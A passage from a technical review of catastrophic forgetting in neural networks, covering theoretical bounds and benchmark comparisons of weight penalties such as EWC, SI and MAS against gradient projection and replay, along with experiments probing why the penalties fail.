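from A's line. This is zero when the lines coincide and when they are perpendicular, and it is largest at 45 degrees, the angle in the example. In this simple case, partly similar tasks interfere most. Very similar tasks forget little in a single step, but they also approach the joint solution slowly, because each projection shortens the remaining distance only by a factor of $\cos\varphi$.

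Evron and colleagues had proved in 2022 and 2023 that forgetting in linear models vanishes when tasks recur in a fixed cycle or at random, provided a joint solution exists. Schliserman and colleagues showed that this fails for networks that are not linear in their weights. Their counterexample has four weights and the output

$$f(x)=(u_1^2-v_1^2)\,x_1+(u_2^2-v_2^2)\,x_2$$

In a simplified version that leaves out a tiny offset the proof requires, task A is to produce an output of at least 1 for the input $(1/9,\,1)$, and task B is to do the same for $(1/9,\,-1)$. Setting $u_1=3$ and the other weights to zero solves both. But training starts from zero, and the nearest solution to A is $u_2=1$, which gives an output of −1 on B. From there, the nearest solution to B is $u_2=0.5$ and $v_2\approx1.12$, which gives −1 on A. The weights $u_1$ and $v_1$ never leave zero, because the input they multiply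 is only one ninth as large as the other input. With both at zero, the outputs on the two tasks are opposites, so the network cannot solve both. With the offset included, Schliserman and colleagues proved that the weights stay at least 2 units from every joint solution, however often the tasks recur.

The Fisher information would not prevent forgetting in this example. When training on A ends, $v_2$ and the output's slope with respect to it are both zero, so EWC gives $v_2$ no importance, even though raising it destroys performance on A.

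There is a positive result for networks that start close enough to a joint solution. If the network is smooth in its weights and a joint solution exists, the distance to the set of joint solutions shrinks geometrically as the tasks recur. For $M$ tasks in random order, the bound on the expected distance after $k$ training rounds is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{k}{M}\cdot\frac{r^2}{4G^2\|\theta^*\|^2}\right)\times\text{initial distance}$$

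For a fixed cycle, $M^2$ replaces $M$, so with ten tasks the guarantee requires ten times as many rounds. Here $\theta^*$ is a joint solution, and $G$ limits how fast the output can change with the weights. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^r$, and in a simple network $r$ is the number of layers. Schliserman and colleagues note that $G$ typically grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee is weaker for deeper networks. They suggest that large pretrained models may start near a joint solution, which would make the result relevant to fine-tuning. However, the result still requires tasks to repeat, and most continual learning benchmarks present each task only once.

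Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, derived bounds that do not need repetition or a particular architecture. They analysed stochastic gradient descent with no penalty, which gives a baseline for what any protection has to improve on. If the slope of the old loss cannot change faster than a constant $\beta$ allows, one step along the new gradient $g$ satisfies

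$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta g)\le L_{\text{old}}(\theta)-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}^\top g+\frac{\beta}{2}\eta^2\|g\|^2$$

Summing this over all later steps gives an upper bound on the rise in the old task's training loss. The middle term becomes the total alignment between old and new gradients, so the bound is lower when the gradients point in similar directions and higher when they conflict. Methods such as GEM and OGD control this alignment, but their first-order guarantees omit the last term, which comes from curvature and accumulates even when the gradients never conflict.

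The size of the curvature term depends heavily on the learning rate. The table gives the factor by which the term grows for task $i$ of $T$, with $N$ steps per task, and the value of that factor for the first of ten tasks with 1,000 steps each.

| Learning rate | Growth factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $N(T-i)$ | 9,000 |
| Decays within each task, then restarts | $(2-1/N)(T-i)$ | about 18 |
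| Keeps decaying across all tasks | $1/(iN)-1/(TN)$ | 0.0009 |

Zheng and colleagues add terms for the gap between performance on training data and on new data. These terms shrink as the number of examples per task grows. All of these bounds are upper bounds, so a constant learning rate need not cause 500 times as much forgetting as one that restarts. The bound for a rate that keeps decaying is so small partly because the weights hardly move during later tasks, which also limits what the network can learn from those tasks.

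## Benchmark results on sequences of tasks

Theory does not settle whether a short summary of old tasks is enough when the tasks are similar, so the question has to be tested by experiment. Early results were encouraging, but later comparisons showed that the good scores depended heavily on what the network had to do at test time.

### The results that raised hopes

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on three permuted MNIST tasks, using a network with two hidden layers of 400 units and 20 passes through each task's data. EWC kept accuracy high on all three. They then lengthened the sequence and compared EWC with dropout, trying 50 random combinations of settings. Dropout had given reasonable results on at most two permutations and did not scale to more. With EWC, the error rate grew only modestly as the sequence got longer. When van de Ven and Tolias ran a ten-task version in 2019,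 final average accuracy was 78.5% with plain training, 94.3% with EWC and 97.6% with joint training, so EWC closed about five-sixths of the gap between plain and joint training.

In the Atari experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten sets of ten games from a pool of 19 and ran each set with four random seeds. Agents with EWC learned to play several games, which plain training never achieved, but their total score stayed below that of ten separate networks, each trained on one game. To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that was smaller where the Fisher information was larger did less harm than uniform noise, so the Fisher information does identify weights that matter. But noise confined to directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information should have done no harm, and it did as much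 as the noise scaled by the Fisher information. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights.

Zenke and colleagues reported similar success for Synaptic Intelligence (SI). On split MNIST, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on five pairs of digits, with ten passes over each pair. Accuracy on the early pairs dropped only slightly with SI but fell to chance without it. On ten permuted MNIST tasks, SI performed about as well as EWC and only slightly worse than joint training.

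"Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence" also reports a test of synaptic intelligence (SI) on colour photographs. A convolutional network was trained with SI on CIFAR-10 and then on five CIFAR-100 tasks, and was compared with fresh networks trained on one task each. On validation images, it matched or beat the fresh networks on the five later tasks and did worse only on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that SI's penalty left the network able to learn, but the comparison favoured SI because each fresh network for the later tasks saw only about 5,000 images, while the shared network had already learned to recognise objects from ten times as many.

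By 2021, gradient projection had raised the scores further. Saha and colleagues tested Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, and on miniImageNet, split into twenty tasks of five classes. Every task had its own output head, which the projection did not constrain. They limited the replay methods to roughly GPM's maximum memory and averaged the results over five runs.

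| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: backward transfer | miniImageNet: accuracy | miniImageNet: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 79.6% | – | 69.5% | – |
| GPM | 72.5% | 0.00 | 60.4% | 0.00 |
| Replay | 71.7% | −0.06 | 58.9% | −0.07 |
| EWC | 68.8% | −0.02 | 52.0% | −0.12 |
| A-GEM | 64.0% | −0.15 | 57.2% | −0.12 |

GPM's backward transfer was zero, but it scored seven points below joint training on CIFAR-100 and nine below on miniImageNet. Forgetting cannot explain that gap, so the network must have learned each task less well in the first place, either because the protected directions limited its learning or because joint training benefits from having all the classes at once. The protected directions account for at least part of the gap, since *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* relaxed the constraint and gained over one point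 on CIFAR-100 and over three on miniImageNet.

Saha and colleagues also tested GPM on a sequence of twenty tasks, each with five related CIFAR-100 classes. GPM reached 57.7% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for twenty separate networks that together had twenty times the capacity. This was a strong result for a single network of fixed size that kept no old images.

### Birds, sounds and new classes

Most early evidence came from small images, and much of it from MNIST. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, added two harder datasets: photographs of 200 bird species, with about 30 training images for each, and recordings of 100 kinds of sound. They passed each photograph or recording through a pretrained network and trained a smaller network on the resulting features. When trained on all the data at once, the smaller network identified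 62.1% of the birds and 46.1% of the sounds.

Their overall score compares a continual learner with that joint result throughout the sequence:

$$\Omega_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{\alpha_{\text{all},i}}{\alpha_{\text{ideal}}}$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{all},i}$ is the accuracy after training session $i$ on everything seen so far, $\alpha_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of the jointly trained network, and $T$ is the number of sessions. A learner that always matched joint training would score 1.

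The first of three tests shuffled the features differently in each session, as permuted MNIST does with pixels. The second taught the network half the classes and then added the rest one at a time. The third taught it one whole dataset and then another. The table compares EWC with plain training and with GeppNet, which stores all the training data and replays it.

| Test | Data | Plain training | EWC | GeppNet |
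|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled features | MNIST | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| | Birds | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| | Sounds | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| New classes | MNIST | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| | Birds | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| | Sounds | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Two datasets | Birds, then sounds | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| | Sounds, then birds | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.46 |

EWC was clearly the best of the three when the network learned two unrelated datasets. Kemker and colleagues suggest that the features of the two datasets overlap little, which makes it easier to find weights that the old task does not need. But protecting the old task also made the network learn the new one less well. After learning the birds, it reached 36.9% on the sounds with EWC, compared with 41.2% with plain training.

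When it had to learn new classes, EWC failed differently on MNIST and on the bird dataset. On MNIST it learned every new digit perfectly but forgot almost everything about the original five. On the birds it learned none of the new species and still lost most of its accuracy on the old ones. A different penalty strength might have traded forgetting for failure to learn, or the reverse, but on the birds the network was neither stable nor plastic.

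EWC barely improved on plain training on permuted MNIST, a result that is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. Kemker and colleagues suggest this is because the original EWC experiments used validation images from all previous tasks to limit forgetting, whereas their own used only images from the current task. The appendix to the EWC paper describes stopping training on a task when the average error on all permutations seen so far kept rising, then restoring the weights to their best earlier values. This use of old data probably isn't the whole explanation, since van de Ven and Tolias later got good results from EWC on the same kind of sequence with a fixed number of training steps, after choosing the penalty strength by a search.

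### The same method in three settings

Van de Ven and Tolias suspected that researchers disagreed about EWC largely because they were testing different things under the same name. In 2019 they ran the same MNIST sequences in the task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental settings, with the same network for every method. Van de Ven and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 and added CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. The table gives final average accuracy in the 2022 experiments, over 20 runs for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-100. The replay method stored 100 images per class.

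| Sequence and setting | Plain sequential training | EWC | SI | Replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 60.1% | 63.0% | 66.9% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 19.9% | 20.6% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 98.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental | 61.4% | 76.3% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 78.8% |
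| Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | 18.4% | 21.7% | 22.6% | 39.0% | 46.9% |
| Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 7.7% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 37.6% | 49.8% |

On the same CIFAR-100 images, divided into the same tasks, EWC closed 86% of the gap between plain and joint training when the network knew the task, 11% in the domain-incremental setting and 1% in the class-incremental setting. Van de Ven and colleagues attribute the class-incremental result to a problem Lesort and colleagues had described, which is that a penalty gives the network no way to compare classes it never sees together.

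That explanation does not cover the domain-incremental results, where every task has the same set of answers. The penalties sometimes work in that setting. On permuted MNIST, which is also domain-incremental, EWC scored 94.3% and SI 95.3%, close to the 95.1% that van de Ven and Tolias obtained by replaying images from a generative model. A possible reason is that each permutation scrambles the pixels in a new way, so different tasks can rely on different weights. Zenke and colleagues found that the first-layer weights that did the learning were uncorrelated from one permutation to the next, and that SI made those in the second layer largely uncorrelated as well. In split MNIST, the pairs share the same pen strokes but assign them to "first digit" or "second digit" more or less arbitrarily, so a new task needs to change the weights that the old one depends on. This reading fits Kemker and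 colleagues' results for two unrelated datasets, although none of these experiments tested it directly.

Gradient methods do somewhat better in the class-incremental setting. A-GEM, which uses stored images only to correct the direction of each training step, reached 65.1% on split MNIST and 20.4% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary replay, which trains directly on the stored images, reached 88.8% and 37.6% with the same number of images and needed less computation.

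GPM is the more interesting exception because it stores no images. Saha and colleagues trained a network on the ten MNIST digits one at a time, then tested whether it could tell all ten apart. GPM reached 70.7%, while EWC scored 10.0%, which is what a network would get by recognising only the last digit. Two methods that replay generated images scored 59.6% and 81.8%. Saha and colleagues took all the scores except GPM's from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. Even so, GPM's score contradicts the claim that every method without old data collapses in this setting, though it is well below what joint training achieves on MNIST.

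### Larger images and uneven tasks

In 2019, De Lange and colleagues compared eleven methods on Tiny ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 20 classes with a separate head for each task. They chose every method's penalty strength by the procedure described earlier, using only the current task's data, and also varied the size of the network. The table shows the final average accuracy for one random order of the tasks. PackNet, which De Lange and colleagues class as parameter isolation, gives each task its own share of the weights and then freezes them.

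| Method | Small network (0.6 million weights) | Base network (3.5 million) | Wide network (9.0 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 16.3% | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| SI | 23.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| EWC | 45.1% | 42.4% | 31.1% |
| Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) | 40.6% | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| Simple replay, 4,500 images | 39.6% | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| PackNet | 46.7% | 49.1% | 47.6% |
| Joint training | 57.0% | 55.7% | 57.3% |

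On the base network, EWC doubled the accuracy of plain training without using any old data, which partly answers the suspicion about tuning. MAS came within nine points of joint training and lost only 1.6 points to forgetting. Two of the survey's authors, Aljundi and Tuytelaars, had helped to design MAS, but its settings were chosen by the same procedure as those of the other methods.

The spread between the three weight-penalty methods is surprising, since Benzing found that they measure almost the same thing. Much of it seems to come from how well each works with imperfect settings. De Lange and colleagues had found in earlier trials that MAS was much less sensitive to the choice of penalty strength than EWC or SI. They also found that SI overfitted. Adding dropout raised SI on the base network from 33.9% to 43.2% and MAS only from 46.9% to 49.0%, which cut the gap between them by more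 than half.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues based EWC partly on the expectation that a large network would have a solution to the new task close to its solution for the old one. If so, adding weights should reduce forgetting. But EWC's forgetting rose from 0.9 points in the small network to 17.1 in the wide one, although joint training worked equally well in both. The same pattern appeared in two other task orders. The selection procedure may be partly responsible, because it relaxes the penalty whenever performance on the new task falls too far below that of plain training, which may happen more often in a wide network. Still, the result does not support the idea that extra capacity alone will make a diagonal penalty effective.

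De Lange and colleagues then tested the methods on less uniform data. They divided iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, into ten broad groups of species. The smallest task had 5 classes and the largest 314, and the number of training images ranged from about 600 to 66,000. Another sequence ran through eight different datasets, including flowers, indoor scenes, aircraft, letters and house numbers. Training on both sequences started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The methods' results now diverged, particularly on the eight datasets, and PackNet performed best. Its average accuracy on iNaturalist was the highest, just ahead of a method that trains a network on each task and then merges the networks, using Fisher information to weight the average. These tests excluded replay because the versions in the survey had no rule for dividing their memory among such unequal tasks.

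The methods ranked differently again on robot control. In *Continual World*, a benchmark that Wołczyk and colleagues published in 2021, a simulated arm learns ten manipulation tasks in turn, such as closing a window or pushing an object past a wall. A longer version repeats the sequence once. EWC forgot far less than plain training, PackNet did best, and replay did poorly, so replay's lead on image classification does not automatically carry over to reinforcement learning.

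Meanwhile, much of the work on images had shifted to the class-incremental setting. In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana and colleagues (2020) evaluated thirteen class-incremental methods on several large image datasets, with small and large changes of subject between tasks and several network designs. In their survey *Class-Incremental Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested seventeen such methods and argued that comparisons are fair only if every method has the same memory budget.

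### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests have not overturned these scores. In their 2025 replication, Loke and colleagues also varied dropout and other settings. They found that EWC forgot much less than plain training on permuted and rotated MNIST, and described it as a potentially viable approach to lifelong learning. But both benchmarks use the same ten digits in every task, so the network never has to distinguish classes it learned at different times. EWC also first looked promising on permuted MNIST.

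Wiest's 2026 tests used harder images. Improved EWC's two-point gain on ImageNet-R is small compared with the 42-point gap between EWC and joint training on class-incremental CIFAR-100 in 2022, even allowing for the difference in datasets. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, also from 2026, uses few-shot tests to examine adaptation to the next task, which accuracy on old tasks does not measure.

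### What the benchmarks make easy

Giving each task its own output head removes one source of forgetting, whatever method is used. Zenke and colleagues used separate heads on split MNIST so that changes in the mix of labels would not disturb the output layer. In the experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, even a network with no protection against forgetting averaged 84% accuracy with separate heads, compared with 20% when it had to choose among all ten digits. A method can therefore score well in this setting by preventing only the milder part of the forgetting.

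Van de Ven and colleagues also divided the weights among the tasks and trained a small separate network for each, which rules out forgetting. On CIFAR-100 these networks averaged 76.8%, slightly more than EWC's 76.3% and two percentage points more than SI. The only layers they shared were the frozen, pretrained convolutional layers that all the methods used. The penalties therefore kept a single shared network almost as accurate as ten separate ones, but sharing weights between tasks did not improve accuracy.

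Tuning a method's settings can reuse data from old tasks without anyone noticing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the strength of the Atari penalty by a search, Zenke and colleagues chose $c$ for permuted MNIST by trying several values on held-out images, and van de Ven and Tolias used a grid search. A network in use goes through its tasks only once, so nobody can rerun the sequence to find the best setting. De Lange and colleagues' results suggest that penalties still help when the sequence can't be rerun, but that the choice of method then depends more on how well it tolerates a poorly chosen setting.

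The usual benchmarks have between five and twenty tasks, which can be too few to show that a network is running out of capacity to learn. In one of Saha and colleagues' own runs of GPM on permuted MNIST, the network's second layer had 100 input directions. GPM reserved 60 for the first task, 22 for the second and the last remaining one for the sixth, so that layer could not change from the seventh task onwards. Average accuracy after ten tasks was still 93.9%, because the first layer had 784 directions and was not yet full. A ten-task benchmark therefore rewards GPM for protecting old knowledge but ends before the network can no longer learn. For soft penalties, De Lange and colleagues warn that small errors build up over long sequences until the weights leave the region that suits the early tasks.

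EWC and GPM need clear boundaries between tasks, which determine when EWC computes the Fisher information and when GPM collects a layer's inputs. Clear boundaries also allow each task's data to be shuffled and reused many times, which van de Ven and Tolias note is no longer possible when one task blends into the next. In their 2024 review, van de Ven and colleagues describe an alternative in which the mixture of tasks changes gradually and old tasks can return, though they say it is unclear how a returning task would help many current methods. The Atari agent relied less on given boundaries. It had to detect when the game had changed, and telling it the correct game improved its score only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, so a change of game is easier to detect than a slow change in the weather on a road.

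The artificial design can also put regularisation methods at a disadvantage. In a split dataset, each class appears in only one task, so the network never trains on it alongside classes from other tasks. Outside the laboratory, someone who learns to recognise cats one month will usually see more cats the next. EWC's near-total failure in class-incremental tests is therefore a worst case, though it occurs on a sequence as simple as five pairs of digits.

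### When storing old data is not an option

Defenders of regularisation can reply that replay performs better because it uses stored data from earlier tasks, which the other methods do without. Masana and colleagues give limited storage and privacy rules as reasons for learning incrementally. A hospital that must delete its patients' scans, for example, cannot replay them. Replay can also need much more memory. In Kemker and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, GeppNet, which uses replay, took up 190 megabytes and EWC about 4.

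Replay's advantage also depends on how much it stores. Van de Ven and colleagues let it keep 100 images per class, a fifth of CIFAR-100's 500 training images per class. De Lange and colleagues limited replay to the memory that a weight penalty needs for its importances, which was enough for 4,500 images, or about 6% of the training set. Simple replay then scored 37.3% on the base network, below both EWC and MAS. iCaRL, which also stores images but classifies a new one by its distance from the average of each class, reached 47.3%, about the same as MAS. Saha and colleagues also found that replay scored lower on permuted MNIST, where it reached 87.2% with 1,000 stored images, compared with 90.0% for EWC and 93.9% for GPM.

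When the network knows the task, or when the tasks share the same possible answers and differ mainly in their inputs, regularisation can be the better choice even on accuracy alone. The case for it is much weaker in class-incremental learning, where EWC and SI gained almost nothing over plain training. A score of 8% is too low to be useful, even where storing images is banned.

A ban on storing old images still leaves options other than regularisation. Van de Ven and colleagues tested a generative classifier, which learns a separate model of what each class looks like and assigns a new image to the class whose model fits it best. It stores no old images and compares classes when it classifies, not during training. It reached 93.8% on split MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-100, where it was three points below joint training. The class models need more memory, with up to three times as many parameters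 as the networks used for the other methods. But the results show that a learner can do well in the hardest of the three settings without old images if it keeps more information about each class than one importance value per weight.

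## Experiments that isolate why the penalties fail

Benchmarks show where weight penalties fail, but they don't identify the cause. EWC may measure importance badly, ignore interactions between weights, or misjudge the sensitivity of whole layers. A better estimate of importance could in principle correct any of these faults. Other suspected causes would remain even if every importance value were right. The damage may be mainly in the output layer, or training may pass through weight settings that perform badly before it reaches good ones. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing or measuring one part of a system at a time.

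### Importance that vanishes with confidence

EWC computes importance at the end of a task, when the network classifies most of its training images confidently. Wiest's derivation implied that such images then get almost no protection. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, worked out what this does to the output layer. Let $z_k$ be the network's score for class $k$, $p_k$ the probability it assigns to that class, and $y_k$ a label that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the empirical Fisher information, the importance of the weights $w_k$ that produce the score is

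$$\Omega_{w_k}=\mathbb E\left[(p_k-y_k)^2\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2\right]$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the first factor is $(0.99-1)^2=0.0001$. The weights that produce a confident, correct answer therefore look unimportant.

Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which measures how strongly the output depends on each weight, has a different fault. The importance it assigns to the same weights grows with the size of the class score $z_k$, whatever its sign. The weights for a wrong class with a score of −10 therefore get as much protection as those for a correct class with a score of 10, although the wrong class's probability is already close to zero and small changes to its score hardly matter. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection.

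Their remedy, logit reversal, changes only the calculation of importance. It flips the sign of every score (or "logit") before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}}$$

The factor $(p_k-y_k)^2$ then becomes $(y_k-\tilde p_k)^2$. Suppose the correct class has a score of 5.3 and two wrong classes have scores of 0. The reversal lowers the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.0025, so its factor rises from 0.0001 to 0.995.

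Logit reversal is a heuristic, and its result no longer estimates curvature. It can also reintroduce redundant protection. The reversed probabilities still add up to 1, so the wrong classes together get nearly all of the probability, and a single wrong class with by far the lowest score would get almost as much importance as the correct one. In practice, the probability seems to spread across the wrong classes. For CIFAR-100 images of one class, Liu and Chang listed the importance of the output weights for five classes. The correct class had about 62% of the five classes' total with logit reversal, 56% with EWC and 33% with MAS.

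EWC's total importance was also far smaller. A larger penalty strength can offset that, but not the imbalance between examples, which arises because EWC takes most of its importance from images that are difficult for the network. Logit reversal probably helps mainly by restoring the influence of images the network has learned well.

Liu and Chang call the modified method EWC-DR, for "done right". They tested it in the class-incremental setting, training a ResNet-18, a common image network, from scratch and storing no images. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into equal tasks.

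| Number of tasks | EWC | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.8% | 29.5% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 23.4% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 13.2% | 18.0% |

With 20 tasks of five classes, a network could score 5% by recognising only the last five classes, so EWC had retained almost nothing from earlier tasks. EWC-DR more than tripled its accuracy but still misclassified 82% of the images. The gains were larger when the first task contained half the classes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 50 classes first and then ten tasks of five, final accuracy rose from 5.8% with EWC to 58.9% with EWC-DR. Half the test images in that design come from the first task, so final accuracy depends heavily on preserving it.

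Liu and Chang also trained a pretrained vision-and-language model on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on the second task, judging statements about pairs of photographs, fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with EWC and from 72.8% to 66.5% with EWC-DR. Both versions learned the last task equally well, so EWC-DR's better retention did not come from learning less.

### Shortcuts in computing the Fisher information

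Some of the shrinkage comes from using the empirical Fisher information instead of the true one, which averages over all possible labels. At a confidence of 0.99, the correct label contributes a squared error of 0.0001 with probability 0.99, and the remaining labels contribute $0.99^2$ with probability 0.01:

$$0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9801\approx0.0099$$

At 99% confidence, the true Fisher value is about 100 times the empirical one. At 50% confidence, both are 0.25. The gap between images classified with 50% and 99% confidence is therefore 25-fold with the true Fisher, compared with 2,500-fold with the empirical version.

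Van de Ven tested how much this matters by comparing five ways to compute the Fisher information. The crudest, common in continual learning software, sums the gradients over a batch before squaring. If two images have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, the average of their squares is 1, but the square of their sum is 0, so the weight looks unimportant even though both images depend on it. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, split into five pairs of classes with a separate output head for each. Each accuracy is the average of 30 runs at that version's best penalty strength.

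| Fisher computation | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |
| Batched, training labels | 83.4% | 667 s |
| Empirical, training labels | 83.3% | 817 s |
| One label per image, drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Exact, 500 images per task | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Exact, all images | 84.9% | 972 s |

The exact version scored 1.6 percentage points higher than the empirical version. Computing the exact version on only 500 images kept most of that gain and took less time than computing the empirical version on all the images. On split MNIST, all the versions reached about 99%, but the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. A researcher who copies the penalty strength from another paper may therefore make EWC look much worse than it is.

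Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, which van de Ven lists among the libraries that use the batched shortcut, and they did not compare logit reversal with the exact Fisher, so computing the exact Fisher might have given some of their improvement without changing the method. Still, van de Ven's gains are small compared with theirs and come from the task-incremental setting, where EWC already worked well. Bad importance estimates cause forgetting, and researchers can partly correct them, but doing so has not made the penalties work on long class-incremental sequences.

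### Weights that act together

An importance value for each weight can be exactly right and still give the wrong penalty. Suppose two tasks have the losses

$$L_A=5(w_1+w_2-2)^2,\qquad L_B=\tfrac12(w_1-w_2-2)^2$$

and training on A has ended at $(1,1)$. A's loss there is 0 and B's is 2. The point $(2,0)$ solves both tasks, because A depends only on the sum of the weights. If one weight rises as much as the other falls, A's loss does not change.

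A's Hessian contains this information:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&10\\10&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries off the diagonal record the link between the weights, and EWC discards them. At strength 1, it therefore minimises

$$\tfrac12(w_1-w_2-2)^2+5(w_1-1)^2+5(w_2-1)^2$$

The two weights move equally far in opposite directions, so we can write $w_1=1+a$ and $w_2=1-a$. The total becomes $2(a-1)^2+10a^2$, which is lowest at $a=1/6$. Training stops near $(1.17,\,0.83)$, where B's loss is about 1.39. Without the penalty, training on B would have taken the weights to $(2,0)$, because B's gradient at $(1,1)$ points in that direction. Task A would have lost nothing there, so the penalty kept B's loss higher without protecting A.

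A weaker penalty would solve this problem, but it would also give less protection against movements that do harm A. If both weights rise by $b$, A's loss rises by $20b^2$, but the diagonal penalty rises by only $10b^2$. Doubling the penalty's strength would correct this, but would also leave B's loss at 1.65 instead of 1.39. No single strength can be right for both movements. The error also grows with the number of linked weights. If A depended on the sum of 100 weights, the penalty for raising them all by the same amount would be 100 times too small.

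If the penalty used the full Hessian, it would equal A's loss exactly and training would reach $(2,0)$. A better estimate can therefore fix this fault, but only if it includes the interactions between weights. Logit reversal and the exact diagonal Fisher both omit them.

### Layers with very different sensitivity

Because of links between a layer's weights, the diagonal entries also don't show how sensitive the layer is as a whole. The top eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian measures the curvature along the direction in which changing the weights increases the loss most. In the example above, that direction is both weights rising together, and the top eigenvalue is 20. Without the link it would be 10, though the diagonal entries would still be 10. *Layers Matter* (Moser, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) proves that the top eigenvalue can be anywhere from one to $d$ times the average diagonal entry,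 where $d$ is the number of weights in the layer. EWC would treat all these cases alike because it uses only the diagonal entries.

They propose to give each layer its own penalty strength, proportional to its top eigenvalue $s_\ell$:

$$\lambda_\ell\propto s_\ell$$

In a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the top eigenvalue was 3,167 in the first main stage and 23.5 in the output layer. Similar measurements on other pretrained networks led Moser and colleagues to a simpler rule of protecting early layers strongly and letting later ones change.

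Moser and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they set each layer's strength to follow the measured eigenvalues. On split CIFAR-100, average accuracy dropped from 45.3% with uniform strengths to 33.0% for ResNet-50, and from 55.5% to 51.0% for ResNet-18. They suggest that this rule protects the first stage so heavily that the rest of the network has too little room to learn. When they softened the ratios between layers by taking square roots, ResNet-18 reached 59.0%, above its uniform baseline, but ResNet-50 still showed no gain.

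The simpler rule had mixed results. In a small network trained from scratch, halving the penalty at each successive layer raised accuracy from 57.2% to 59.8%, though the spreads between runs slightly overlap. Forgetting tended to rise as the penalty on later layers weakened, so the improvement came from learning new tasks better. In a pretrained image transformer, slowing learning in the early layers raised final accuracy from 91.35% to 91.80% over five task orders. However, Moser and colleagues found that this network's most sensitive block was near the end, so the gain does not support the theory behind the rule.

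Their analysis also assumes that layers do not interact, which their own measurements contradict. They used the Hessian to estimate how much the weight changes from training on a second task damaged performance on the first. Leaving out interactions between layers reduced the estimate to 71% of its full value for ResNet-18 and 50% for ResNet-50. Adjusting the penalty's strength for each layer can improve results by a few points, but it cannot restore information about interactions that the penalty never stored.

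### Old information behind a failing output

Accuracy measures the network's final answers, which can be wrong even when its hidden layers still contain the information the old task needs. For example, if training only shuffled the order of the features that enter the output layer, every old answer could be wrong although no information had been lost (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022, *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*).

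Davari and colleagues used linear probes to look for information about an old task that remained in a network's features. A probe is a new linear classifier trained on the frozen network's features, using labelled data from the old task. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Without a regularisation penalty, the network's own accuracy on ImageNet fell steeply, but a probe's accuracy fell much less and could rival that of a probe on a network trained with EWC.

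EWC with a very strong penalty kept the most ImageNet accuracy by either measure but learned the new tasks worst. The table shows accuracy on each new task straight after training on it.

| Training | Scenes | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56.9% | 54.5% | 89.3% |
| EWC, strength 500 | 52.5% | 47.8% | 85.9% |
| EWC, strength 8,000 | 42.1% | 38.3% | 79.1% |

More recent studies find much of the damage near the output. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) examined a ResNet-18 whose accuracy on the first task fell to zero. A probe on the last block of layers still reached 46.8%, down from 61.6% before the later tasks, and probes on the three earlier blocks lost no accuracy. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) followed a network through 50 tasks and also found that the features in deeper layers deteriorated more.

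An output layer with unchanged weights can still fail if the features it receives have changed. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a case in which later training made shared features larger without disturbing their arrangement, and the old classifier made errors because it had been fitted to smaller values. Protecting only the features or only the output layer may therefore not be enough. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) tested this in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. The final score was 12.1 with only the output side protected, 53.6 with only the rest of the network protected, and 71.6 with both protected. In all three cases, probes could still decode the earlier tasks well.

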